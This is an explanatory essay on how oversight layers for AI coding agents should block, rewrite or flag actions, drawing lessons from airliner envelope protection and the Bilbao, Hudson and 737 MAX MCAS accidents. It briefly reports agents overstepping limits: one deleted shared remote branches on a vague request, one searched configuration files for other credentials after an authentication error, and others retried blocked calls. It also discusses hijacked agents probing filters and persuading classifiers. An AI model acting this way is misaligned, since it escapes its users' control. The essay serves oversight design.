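# Silent override or open flag: how AI oversight layers should intervene, and what aviation shows

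## What an oversight layer does when it steps in, and who is told

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or steering a machine. An oversight layer is a separate mechanism that checks the agent's chosen actions and can stop or change them before they take effect. Airliners have had similar layers for decades, in flight-control software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load. Engineers call this envelope protection. The operator is the person who supervises the machine and has to act when it goes wrong, such as an airline pilot or, for a coding agent that writes and runs software, usually the developer who gave it the task.

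Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for approval before most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a new default for most subscribers, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Whoever builds such a layer has to choose what happens to a blocked action and who is told about it. An intervention is a silent override for any party that isn't told, and a flagged intervention for any party that is, with or without a reason. The same intervention can be silent for the agent and flagged for the developer, or the reverse, so any description of an intervention as "silent" needs to specify the party.

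### What the layer can do to an action

The proposed action is the one the agent chose, and the executed action is the one that happens after the layer has acted. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard machinery in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. A monitor computes a safety margin Δ(s, a) for the proposed action a in situation s, and a fallback policy supplies an action known to be safe. An intervention rule, usually a simple switch, decides which action runs. If Δ(s, a) is above a set minimum, a goes ahead, and otherwise the fallback action runs instead.

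That switch is one of four ways an oversight layer can intervene. The layer can block the proposed action, replace it with another, weaken it by letting only part of it through, or pause and ask a human.

Weakening is easiest to see in a machine with continuous controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an F-16 fighter fitted with a layer that blends the pilot's command with a pre-planned recovery manoeuvre, using a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, and at λ = 1 the recovery manoeuvre takes over completely. In between, the mixture shifts towards recovery as the aircraft nears the edge of the safe region. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a rougher equivalent for software agents, called "narrow", which lets the agent continue with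 fewer permissions.

Tallam's specification for "modify" has the layer rewrite the agent's proposed action and return the new version "as if it had been the original", without telling the agent. In Tallam's example, the agent has put a sensitive identifier into a command, and the layer replaces it with a coded reference. The change is benign, but the agent then reasons from a command it never wrote. Tallam also includes rollback, which undoes an action after the fact. Rollback is more a repair than a check, and it can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email.

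Some designs inform without stopping anything. The "reflection" setting in *MAS-Guard* (2026), a set of guardrails for groups of AI agents, sends the agent feedback about a doubtful step but lets the step go ahead. If a layer can also stop a step without telling anyone, designers need to decide separately whether it should stop a step and whether it should tell anyone.

### The last word, and who hears of it

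Whether a limit is hard or soft determines who has the final say. The pilot or agent cannot exceed a hard limit while the protection is working. Airbus (2023) notes that its own protections survive any single failure but can drop out after certain combinations of failures. A soft limit resists or warns, but lets a determined pilot or an authorised person exceed it. Aviation Today (1999) described Boeing's limits as sounding a warning and making the controls heavier, while still letting the pilot exceed them by pulling harder.

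Hard limits need not be secret, although people tend to assume they are. Anthropic tells its customers that the classifier will never approve sending their code or secrets to an outside destination. An autopilot that the crew can disconnect at any moment may still spend an hour correcting for a growing fault without alerting anyone. Crews could also switch off MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim software, but Boeing left its workings out of the pilot manuals.

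An oversight layer can let the user override a block that the agent cannot. In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve many blocked actions from a list, or in conversation with a message that names the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For the category of actions the classifier never approves, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

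Developers can also attach their own checks to Claude Code, which are small programs that run before each action. According to Anthropic's reference page for these checks, the reason for a denial goes to the agent, and the reason for a confirmation request goes to the user. The reason for an approval goes only to a debugging log, even when the check has rewritten the command. GitHub's toolkit for building on its Copilot agent offers nearly the same options (allow, deny, ask and rewrite), but according to its documentation, the reason for a denial goes to the user.

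The possible audiences are the agent at run time, the agent in training, the operator, the user, and a later investigator. Information about a block reaches the agent at run time only if a message about it enters the text the agent is working from. When a developer trains the agent or its successor on records of past behaviour, the information it receives depends on what those records contain. The operator and user are often the same person when the agent writes code. They are different people when, for example, a bank runs a chatbot that its staff supervise, and the customer may not know that a layer changed the reply. The investigator arrives after the damage and has only the log. Tallam argues for designing that log from the start as evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders, which requires more than keeping whatever the software happened to print.

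### One request, four designs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository. Local branches are stored on the developer's computer, while remote branches are stored on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic explains that auto mode would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

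Suppose a layer catches the command. What does each party believe a minute later? (For the agent, "believes" means only what its working text contains and what it will act on.)

The first option is a layer that drops the command and reports success. The branches are safe, but the agent's working text records a deletion that never happened. The agent tells the user that the old branches are gone, and the user believes it until a colleague mentions one of them. If the agent later lists the branches, it will find them still there, can only explain this as a fault, and may well try to delete them again. Nobody has discovered that the request was ambiguous. An investigator who reads the agent's transcript will find a false statement in it, and can correct it only if the layer kept its own record of both the proposed and the executed action. An advantage of this design is that an agent hijacked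 by an attacker learns nothing about where the filter is.

If the layer returns a bare error, the agent correctly learns that the deletion failed, but it can't tell a deliberate refusal from a dropped connection or an expired password. It may then treat the refusal as a fault and try to get around it. In another case adapted from Anthropic's log, for example, an agent that ran into an authentication error searched configuration files for other credentials it might use. More often, agents just repeat the call. In tests of a guardrail for tool-using agents, *LEANGUARD* (2026) found that agents often retried the identical call after an unexplained denial, and that adding feedback cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The user believes the agent's interpretation of the error, which is probably that the server is having trouble.

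If the denial includes a reason, the agent can work out which actions are still allowed. It deletes the local branches, leaves the shared ones alone, and tells the user. Auto mode works roughly this way. It sends the agent the denial with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The reason can be brief, often just the name of the rule. The user still depends on the agent to report the block honestly, unless the layer has a separate channel. Claude Code shows the user a notification and keeps a list of recently blocked actions, but a block caused by the classifier failing to give a readable verdict appears in neither. An explanation also doesn't help every agent. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compared the same intervention with and without a visible warning, and the warning helped one model and hurt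 another.

The last design stops the run and shows the user the command before it executes. The user answers "local only", so the agent and the user have the same understanding of what happened, and the log matches it. This is the best outcome of the four if the user reads the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of such permission prompts. A user who approves this one out of habit loses the branches, and the log will show that a human authorised it. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so Claude Code denies the command and gives the agent a reason.

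### Reading a cockpit as a model of AI oversight

Aviation has a much longer record of such interventions than AI, and it can be compared to AI in two ways that are easy to confuse.

In one, the pilot corresponds to the AI agent. The pilot proposes an action by moving the controls, and the software limits it. The parallel is very close in the F-16 trials, because Singletary and colleagues designed their layer to supervise both human pilots and AI flight controllers. Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, it supervised a human pilot, and the limits on load, altitude and position held every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

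A pilot can also be compared to the developer, since the pilot supervises automation that does the flying. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman suggests that a first officer flying by hand might have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". He also points out that the autopilot physically turned the control wheel, so the crew could in principle have seen the problem coming, but nothing drew their attention to it. By the same standard, recording an intervention in a log that no one opens does not count as telling the operator.

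The lesson for AI depends on whether the pilot is compared to the developer or to the agent. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, written for the American pilots' union, argues that crews must be able to override protective systems because no designer can foresee every situation. He cites an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993 and skimmed on the water. The software did not detect that the plane was on the ground and locked out reverse thrust. The argument is good, but it concerns a person who carries final responsibility. Applied to AI, it supports letting the developer override the oversight layer much more than it supports letting the agent do so.

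The comparison has weak points. Envelope protection guards physical limits. A wing stalls above a critical angle to the oncoming air, whatever the pilot intends, so the main worry is a wrong sensor reading. A classifier has to judge whether an instruction like "clean up old branches" covers a particular deletion, and it is sometimes wrong even when everything is working. Anthropic's early figures for auto mode were a false-positive rate (harmless actions blocked) of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions and a false-negative rate (dangerous actions let through) of 17% on 52 real cases. With so few cases, the actual false-negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

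Even a 0.4% false-positive rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. Pilots can usually assume that a limit is in the right place, but a blocked coding agent or its user often cannot, so an explanation and a way to appeal are more useful to them than they would be in a cockpit.

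Pilots also risk their own lives, so when one pushes against a limit, there is a decent chance that the pilot has seen a real danger, such as a mountain. An AI agent loses nothing if the branches are deleted, and it may be following instructions planted in a web page, so its insistence is weaker evidence that the oversight layer is wrong. Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent could not persuade it to approve an action.

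Pilots learn from running into a limit, but a developer can also retrain an AI agent on the record of an intervention. The result depends on how the layer intervened and how the training process uses that intervention. Cao and colleagues point out that once a hard filter takes over, the executed action no longer depends on what the agent chose. Several different unsafe proposals then lead to the same safe outcome, so the agent gets little signal about how to avoid the next intervention.

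## Hard and soft limits in airliners

On older airliners, cables and hydraulic lines carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the cockpit controls send electrical signals to computers that move the surfaces, so software can change a command before it takes effect. Airbus introduced hard limits on the A320 in 1988, while Boeing gave its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, soft limits. Pilots and engineers have argued about the difference ever since, and they can now cite flight tests, several accidents and one statistic.

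### What happens when the pilot keeps pulling

Airbus calls its standard set of control rules "normal law". In ordinary flight, pulling back on the sidestick requests a load factor, which is the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, measured in g. The computers then move the tail surfaces as far as necessary to produce it. Rogers, who flew both an A330 and a 777 for his comparison, gives these limits:

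| | Airbus normal law | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to +2.5 g, or 0 to +2 g with flaps out | Heavier controls, no warning at 2.5 g |
| Bank | 67° | Heavier controls and warnings |
| Pitch | 30° nose-up, 15° nose-down | No fixed limit |
| Angle of attack | A maximum below the stall | Heavier controls and a shaking column, then a stall |
| Speed, with the stick fully forward | Settles 16 knots above the maximum operating speed | Heavier controls and warnings |

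Some of the Airbus limits depend on each other. According to training notes from The Airline Pilots, an A320 stays at 67° of bank only while the pilot holds the stick fully to one side, and rolls back to 33° when the pilot lets go. If the angle-of-attack protection is active, the bank limit drops to 45°.

The angle-of-attack limit is the most complicated. CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), a report by the Spanish accident commission, gives the thresholds for an A320 with its flaps fully extended. If the pilot holds the stick fully back as the speed falls, the stick commands a load factor until the angle of attack reaches 12°, and an angle of attack after that. Releasing the stick then gives 12°, and holding it fully back gives 15°, the maximum. At 13° the engines go to full thrust automatically, unless the aircraft is within 100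 feet of the ground. The pilot can keep pulling without stalling the wing, but the aircraft may still sink because the protection can't make up for a lack of speed.

The pilot gets some signs of this. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a case study by the US aviation regulator (FAA), describes coloured bands on the airspeed scale that mark where the protection starts and where it reaches its maximum. *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a flight simulator manual from FlyByWire Simulations, also lists an amber reading that appears when the load factor stays above 1.4 g or below 0.7 g for more than two seconds. Both displays show how the aircraft is flying, but not how much of the pilot's command the computers have carried out.

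On the 777, the same pull gets heavier as the aircraft approaches the stall. A marker on the display shows the highest safe nose attitude, and then a motor called the stick shaker rattles the control column. A pilot who keeps pulling will stall the aircraft. A guarded overhead switch shuts off the main flight computers and connects the controls directly to the surfaces. Rogers found that although the controls get heavier with load factor, nothing warns the pilot at 2.5 g, so a pilot could exceed the design limit without realising it.

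Philosophy may not have been Airbus's only reason for choosing hard limits. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan suggesting that increasing resistance works badly on a control that moves only a short distance. Once Airbus had chosen a small sidestick, hard limits may have been its only practical option.

### Corrections that nobody announces

Most airliners also have a yaw damper, which senses when the tail starts to swing from side to side and moves the rudder to stop it. It works throughout the flight without alerting the pilots. The Airline Pilots' notes describe another aid, which deflects surfaces on the A320's wing to reduce the load on its structure. According to the Airbus training manual, as quoted by the pilots' site Code7700, the computers also add a nose-down command below 100 feet during landing, so that the pilot has to pull back steadily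 to land, as in a conventional aircraft.

Rogers argues at length against hard limits but doesn't object to any of these. The most likely reason is that a yaw damper never opposes what the pilot is trying to do, since pilots don't want the tail to swing. On most aircraft types, it also can move the rudder only a few degrees, and a light comes on if it stops working. The landing correction makes the aircraft more predictable because it reproduces the feel that pilots learned on other aircraft.

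Aviation Today reported an exchange on this point between Rogers and John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington. Lauber argued that pilots already give up control to anti-skid brakes, which stop the aircraft better than they could. Rogers replied that pilots still work the brakes with their feet and can switch the anti-skid off. Lauber's example seems closer to a yaw damper than to a hard limit. A pilot who stamps on the brakes wants to stop, and anti-skid helps. A pilot who pulls for 3 g and gets 2.5 g has asked for something and not received it. (Lauber might answer that the pilot really wants to miss the mountain, and that the limit helps with that too.)

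Silent correction became harmful on the China Airlines 747. The autopilot was doing what the crew wanted, but they would probably have acted differently if they had noticed how large its correction had become. This suggests that an oversight layer should report a correction when the operator would act differently on hearing about it. A layer that replaces a password with a coded reference in an agent's command can probably do so without a message each time, but forty replacements in an hour would warrant a message.

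### The case for letting the pilot through

Besides his general argument about unforeseen situations, Rogers has a more specific one about strength. An airliner's structure has to withstand 50% more than its 2.5 g limit, or about 3.8 g, and he thinks a pilot about to hit the ground should be able to use the margin. The gain in height can be large. For an aircraft pulling out of a dive at constant speed V and dive angle γ, the height lost is roughly

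(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where n is the load factor and g here is the acceleration due to gravity. From a 30° dive at 350 knots, this comes to about 930 feet at 2.5 g and 510 feet at 3.8 g.

Rogers extends the calculation to the end of a flight, when an A320 weighs less, and works out that the same total load on the wings would allow 4.9 g. He concedes, citing a conversation with Airbus's head of engineering, that no engineering analysis supports the figure. The engines, for example, weigh as much at the end of the flight as at the start, so their mountings would have to bear the full 4.9 g.

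Rogers's best example of a limit in the wrong place is the original F-16 fighter. Its designers had not predicted a deep stall that pilots later encountered, and the limits kept pilots from making the control movements needed to recover. Their only option was to eject, until the manufacturer added a manual override. He also worries about limits that act on false sensor readings.

His own flight tests give his argument less support. He and his colleagues simulated an escape from rising ground, starting from a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. With flaps and wheels down, the A330 dropped 35 feet below its starting height when the pilot pulled the stick fully back, and 75 feet with the gentler pull that airlines usually taught. Pilots needed no special training to use the full pull. The 777, also set up for landing, dropped 67 feet with the most abrupt pull and 50 feet with a gentler one. The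 abrupt pull also set off the stick shaker at 30° nose-up and left the aircraft unable to climb any further after it had gained 900 feet. With flaps and wheels up and more speed, an abrupt pull helped in both aircraft, and the 777 reached the higher load factor.

The team found no distinct advantage for soft limits in these manoeuvres, and hard limits gave more consistent results. Familiarity may explain part of that, since the pilots who flew the A330 all held A320 ratings and none was rated on the 777. They still preferred soft limits, which Rogers calls a "subjective judgement". The preference rests on emergencies that no one has thought of, which a test programme can't include. The tests also revealed that no US airline was teaching the full-back-stick escape that Airbus recommended, because none thought it prudent. United Airlines, whose crews had been getting little of the hard limit's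 benefit, changed its procedure as a result of the tests.

China Airlines 006 is the usual real-world example for Rogers's side. According to Aviation Today, the crew pulled about 5 g while recovering the 747 from its dive. The force tore off the left elevator, most of the right one and large parts of the tailplane, but they landed safely in San Francisco. Airbus software would not have allowed that pull. It is less clear whether the crew needed it. They regained control at around 9,000 feet, so a gentler recovery might also have worked, though it would have used up more of the remaining height. Lauber replied that an Airbus would never have entered the dive, because its low-speed protection would have given up altitude to maintain flying speed. That is plausible, but Lauber was speaking for Airbus about another manufacturer's aircraft.

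Rogers proposes a compromise of hard limits with an override button on the stick. Each press would allow another half g. Lauber objected that airlines would have to train pilots to use the button without any data to base the training on, and that the extra half g could turn the beginnings of a stall into a real one. A coding agent that lets its user approve a blocked command works in much the same way, except that the user usually has time to think.

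### The case for stopping the pilot

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop flying as Continental Connection 3407 slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The stick shaker went off, and the captain pulled back on the control column when he should have lowered the nose. As the aircraft stalled, its stick pusher forced the column forward to lower the nose, but he pulled against that too. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

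The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2010), noted in a letter on the crash that the captain had earlier set the reference speeds switch to "increase", a setting for icing conditions. This made the shaker go off at a higher speed, while the wing still had some margin before stalling. The captain overrode both the warning and a physical force against him, which together are about as much as a soft limit can provide. With working sensors, an A320's computers would have kept the wing from stalling however hard he pulled.

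Colgan 3407 and China Airlines 006 concern different limits, so they don't really contradict each other. A pilot who exceeds an angle-of-attack limit normally gains nothing, because a wing produces less lift past the stalling angle. Exceeding 2.5 g does give the pilot more performance, at the risk of damaging the aircraft. Rogers's argument is therefore much stronger for load factor than for angle of attack, provided the limit is in the right place and the sensors are accurate.

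The choice between hard and soft limits also depends on how often each mistake happens. Lauber argued that most fatal accidents involve either loss of control or flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Airbus designed for those. He said an ordinary airline pilot could go through a career rarely exceeding 1.25 g. Cases in which a hard limit prevents an accident also attract less attention than the well-known accidents in which a limit got in the way. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), by the French accident investigator BEA, describes an Air France A321 whose speed fell unnoticed on the approach to Paris in 2012. The protection triggered and nobody was hurt, and few people outside aviation have heard of the flight.

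### Bilbao, 2001

Iberia flight 1456, an A320 with 143 people on board, approached Bilbao at night in gusty wind on 7 February 2001. Just above the runway it was sinking at about 1,200 feet per minute. Both pilots pulled back to raise the nose for landing, a manoeuvre called the flare, but the nose did not rise. The aircraft struck the runway nose-wheel first, with a peak vertical acceleration of 4.75 g, and the nose gear collapsed. One passenger was seriously injured, apparently in the evacuation, and the aircraft was beyond economic repair.

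The sensors and computers were working. CIAIAC traced the accident to the way the software decided when to start the angle-of-attack protection. It compared the 12° threshold with an anticipated angle,

α(anticipated) = α + f × (rate of change of α),

where α is the actual angle of attack and f depends on how far back the stick is. With 5° of back stick or less, f is 0, and it rises to 1 at 10°. Airbus had added the rate term so that the protection would start earlier in violent manoeuvres.

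At Bilbao the actual angle of attack never exceeded 10°, but an updraught was increasing it by an average of 3° or 4° per second in the critical second. The two sidesticks move independently and the computers add their inputs, so the combined pull soon passed 10° and f reached 1. The anticipated angle exceeded the threshold for at least a moment, which triggered the protection.

The pilots then couldn't get out of it, because the software required them to push the stick forward and they were pulling back as the runway approached. A drop in airspeed may also have activated a second feature, which damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft alternately trades speed for height and height for speed. This feature lowers the nose when the speed falls, which makes sense at altitude but not fifty feet above a runway.

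The crew heard two kinds of warning, "sink rate" and "dual input". Neither referred to the protection, so the override was silent to them. But a message probably would not have saved the landing. The sequence took about five seconds, and a pilot who read "protection active" would still have had to work out that the remedy was to push towards the ground.

Airbus fed the recorded data into a simulation and got the same behaviour, which confirmed that the aircraft had behaved as designed. Simulations with earlier software, which lacked the rate term, did not reproduce the accident. As a stopgap, Airbus told crews to approach faster and with less flap in gusty conditions, and to abandon the landing at once if the sink-rate warning sounded below 200 feet. It then removed the rate term and made the protection easier to exit near the ground. The French authorities required the new software across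 the A320 family by the end of 2002. According to FlightGlobal, this was the second time Airbus had modified the same control law.

The release from a protection is evidently easy to design badly. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports an NTSB finding that, on another aircraft with a sidestick, rapid, large stick movements could delay the release of the angle-of-attack limiter. A struggling pilot is likely to make such movements.

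### The Hudson, 2009

The changes after Bilbao left the damping feature in place, and it played a part when US Airways flight 1549, also an A320, ditched in the Hudson River on 15 January 2009. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the water after the aircraft flew into a flock of geese and lost almost all thrust. All 155 people on board survived.

NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) found that the aircraft flew its last 200 feet 15 to 19 knots below the captain's intended minimum speed. He pulled the stick fully back in the last 50 feet. The stall protection kept the wing from stalling but limited the flare. The NTSB's performance study, which pilots quote in the forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, shows that the nose rose from 9.5° to 11° and settled back to 9.5°, with the stick still fully back at the end. The study attributes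 the weakened response to the damping feature. At touchdown the wing was about 3.5° below its maximum permitted angle.

The aircraft hit the water at 13 feet per second, according to the FAA, while its certification had assumed 3.5 feet per second. The impact broke open the rear fuselage. The limiter accounts for little of this. The NTSB attributed the difficulty in flaring and the damage partly to the low airspeed, and the unused 3.5° could have softened the landing only somewhat. In an aircraft without protection, pulling fully back at that speed might well have caused a stall.

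Neither pilot knew that the software could weaken a pull in this way, because Airbus's training did not cover it. The A320 does have a spoken warning for low speed, "SPEED SPEED SPEED", but warnings about terrain take priority over it. Fifteen of those sounded between 300 feet and the water, and the low-speed warning never did. The designers had provided a flag, and a less useful one displaced it. (The crew knew that they were close to the surface.)

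After its investigation, the NTSB (2010) recommended that operators of Airbus aircraft teach pilots which protection features can affect the response to the stick. In 2013, the FAA told its inspectors to check that training covers the effects of envelope protection. When an intervention lasts only a few seconds, training may be the only time when telling the human operator about it is useful.

### Did hard limits cut accidents by 89%?

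Airbus states that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for "the latest generations of commercial aircraft" with envelope protection, but it gives no baseline, period or count. Its accident statistics usually sort jets into four generations, so the figure presumably compares the accident rate per flight of the fly-by-wire generation with that of the generation before it.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain a fall of that size. If the newer generation had five such accidents where the older rate would predict 45, the true reduction would be between about 74% and 96%, allowing for random variation in the five.

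The harder problem is that other things changed along with the flight controls. Newer jets have better displays and more reliable systems, and they may have gone disproportionately to airlines with good training and maintenance. Training also improved, especially in recovering from stalls, and an older generation's record may include decades when flying was more dangerous. A fair test would compare both generations over the same years and at similar airlines, and Airbus does not say whether it did this. Envelope protection is designed to prevent loss of control, so it very likely accounts for a good part of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from the figure.

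The accident data also can't show that hard limits are better than soft ones. Airbus's examples of aircraft with envelope protection include Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits that pilots can push through. Comparing the two designs would mean splitting an already small number of accidents, some of which happened after the protections had stopped working, as they did on Air France 447.

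## Overrides triggered by faulty data

At Bilbao and on the Hudson, the flight computers had accurate readings of the angle of attack. When the reading is false, the same kind of software can push a healthy aircraft towards the ground while the pilots try to hold it up. This happened on at least five airliner flights between 2008 and 2019. Three landed, and two crashed, killing 346 people.

### How MCAS worked

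The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing's tests showed that the new engines and housings would probably make the controls too light at high angles of attack to meet the certification rules. So Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the crash of Lion Air flight 610, Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older model that pilots would need no simulator training.

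MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. MCAS ran on one flight computer at a time, used only the sensor on that computer's side, and never compared the two sensors' readings.

Pilots trim an aircraft by setting the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a steady push or pull on the control column. In the design Boeing assessed in 2012, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. In March 2016 Boeing raised this limit to 2.5° at low speed. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but using the switch also reset MCAS. If the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again.

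MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down trim system, had a limit on each activation but none on the total. Shortly before the Lion Air crash, the stabiliser stood at 5.4° on the cockpit scale, where zero is the nose-down stop, so two full activations could have moved it almost to that stop. Any oversight layer that can act repeatedly has the same weakness if its designers cap each intervention but not the total, including software that rewrites an AI agent's commands a little at a time.

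On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column automatically stopped any nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down even while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutout while MCAS was active. A 737 pilot's natural reaction of pulling back therefore no longer stopped the trim, and nothing in the manuals or training explained why. Boeing had discussed MCAS with Indonesian regulators in April 2017, when they were approving the aircraft, but the pilots had not heard of it.

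### Lion Air 043 and 610

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that read about 21° too high. That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as flight 043. The stick shaker activated at take-off and stayed on for the rest of the flight, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The captain gave the first officer control, compared the instruments and decided his own were wrong.

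After the flaps were retracted, MCAS began trimming the nose down, and the first officer complained that the aircraft was "too heavy to hold back". A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that they were diving. The captain then used two switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

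None of them had been told about MCAS. In his safety report, the captain wrote that the Speed Trim System, a familiar function that adjusts the stabiliser during the climb, was "running to the wrong direction". His diagnosis was slightly wrong, but the switches worked for either fault.

He told the engineers in Jakarta about the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not about the stick shaker or the trim switches. They flushed the air-pressure system for his instruments and released the aircraft. An "AOA DISAGREE" alert should have come on, since the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10° for more than ten seconds. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing had found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for 2020.

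Boeing reasoned that the alert gave supplementary information and that its checklist required no action from the pilots. But the missing alert may have mattered most to the maintenance engineer. KNKT thinks the crew of flight 043 would most likely have logged the alert, and that the matching repair procedure would have led the engineer to the faulty sensor.

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta the next morning with a different crew, who had not discussed the previous faults during their preparations. The stick shaker activated and the instruments disagreed, as they had on the previous flight. The captain called for the "Airspeed Unreliable" checklist, and the first officer took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to start reading it. Air traffic control, told only of a "flight control problem", gave them eight heading changes.

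After the first MCAS activation the crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes. Then they retracted the flaps and it came back. Over the next five minutes it activated 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. He then asked the first officer to take control, without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. KNKT's timeline gives what followed:

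| Seconds after the request | MCAS trims nose-down for | First officer trims nose-up for | Last trim reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 |
| 27 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 |
| 39 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 |
| 55 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 |

The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force. Certification rules allow 75 pounds for a brief pull with both hands. The aircraft hit the sea about 66 seconds after the captain's request, killing all 189 people on board.

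Norman expected a human pilot, unlike an autopilot, to mention corrections like these. The Lion Air captain made 21 and said nothing about them. KNKT could not determine why. He may have been too busy, may not have noticed how much he was trimming, or may have assumed that his colleague would see the need without being told.

### The pilots Boeing had in mind

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, trim against it immediately and follow their memorised procedures. US certification guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". As KNKT explains, this rating meant Boeing did not have to trace in detail how the failure could occur.

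Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. The test pilots felt the column get heavier and could see the trim wheel turning beside them. They did not experience the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude alerts, because Boeing had not simulated the false sensor reading that would cause all of these at once. Boeing also did not consider repeated activations. KNKT's report contains conflicting accounts of whether Boeing tried the enlarged 2.5° movement in the simulator.

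Pilots could see a sign of MCAS acting, because the trim wheel turns whenever the stabiliser moves. But the Speed Trim System also turns the wheel, most often during take-off and climb, so a moving wheel would not have seemed unusual to a 737 pilot. The NTSB found that the crews of flight 043, flight 610 and the later Ethiopian flight each reacted differently, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers take account of every alarm a failure can set off, and that the FAA require systems that show pilots which action comes first.

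### Ethiopian 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° above the right one. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor. The Ethiopian investigators omitted the evidence for this from their final report.

MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of it. Five seconds later it activated again. He countered that too, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. They tried trimming by hand, but it did not work, probably because of the air loads on the tail, so they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short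 electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS in response to a false reading. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* criticised the investigators for neglecting the crew's role in the accident. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopians omitted them. Neither Aviation Week nor the NTSB disputes that MCAS was acting on false data.

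Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can now always overpower it with the column. These changes protect even a pilot who has never heard of MCAS. The repaired "AOA DISAGREE" alert and the new manuals and training make the system and its sensor faults more visible to pilots.

### Airbus protections with false data

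Airbus described its angle-of-attack protection to pilots from the start, and its aircraft have three sensors. False data have still set it off.

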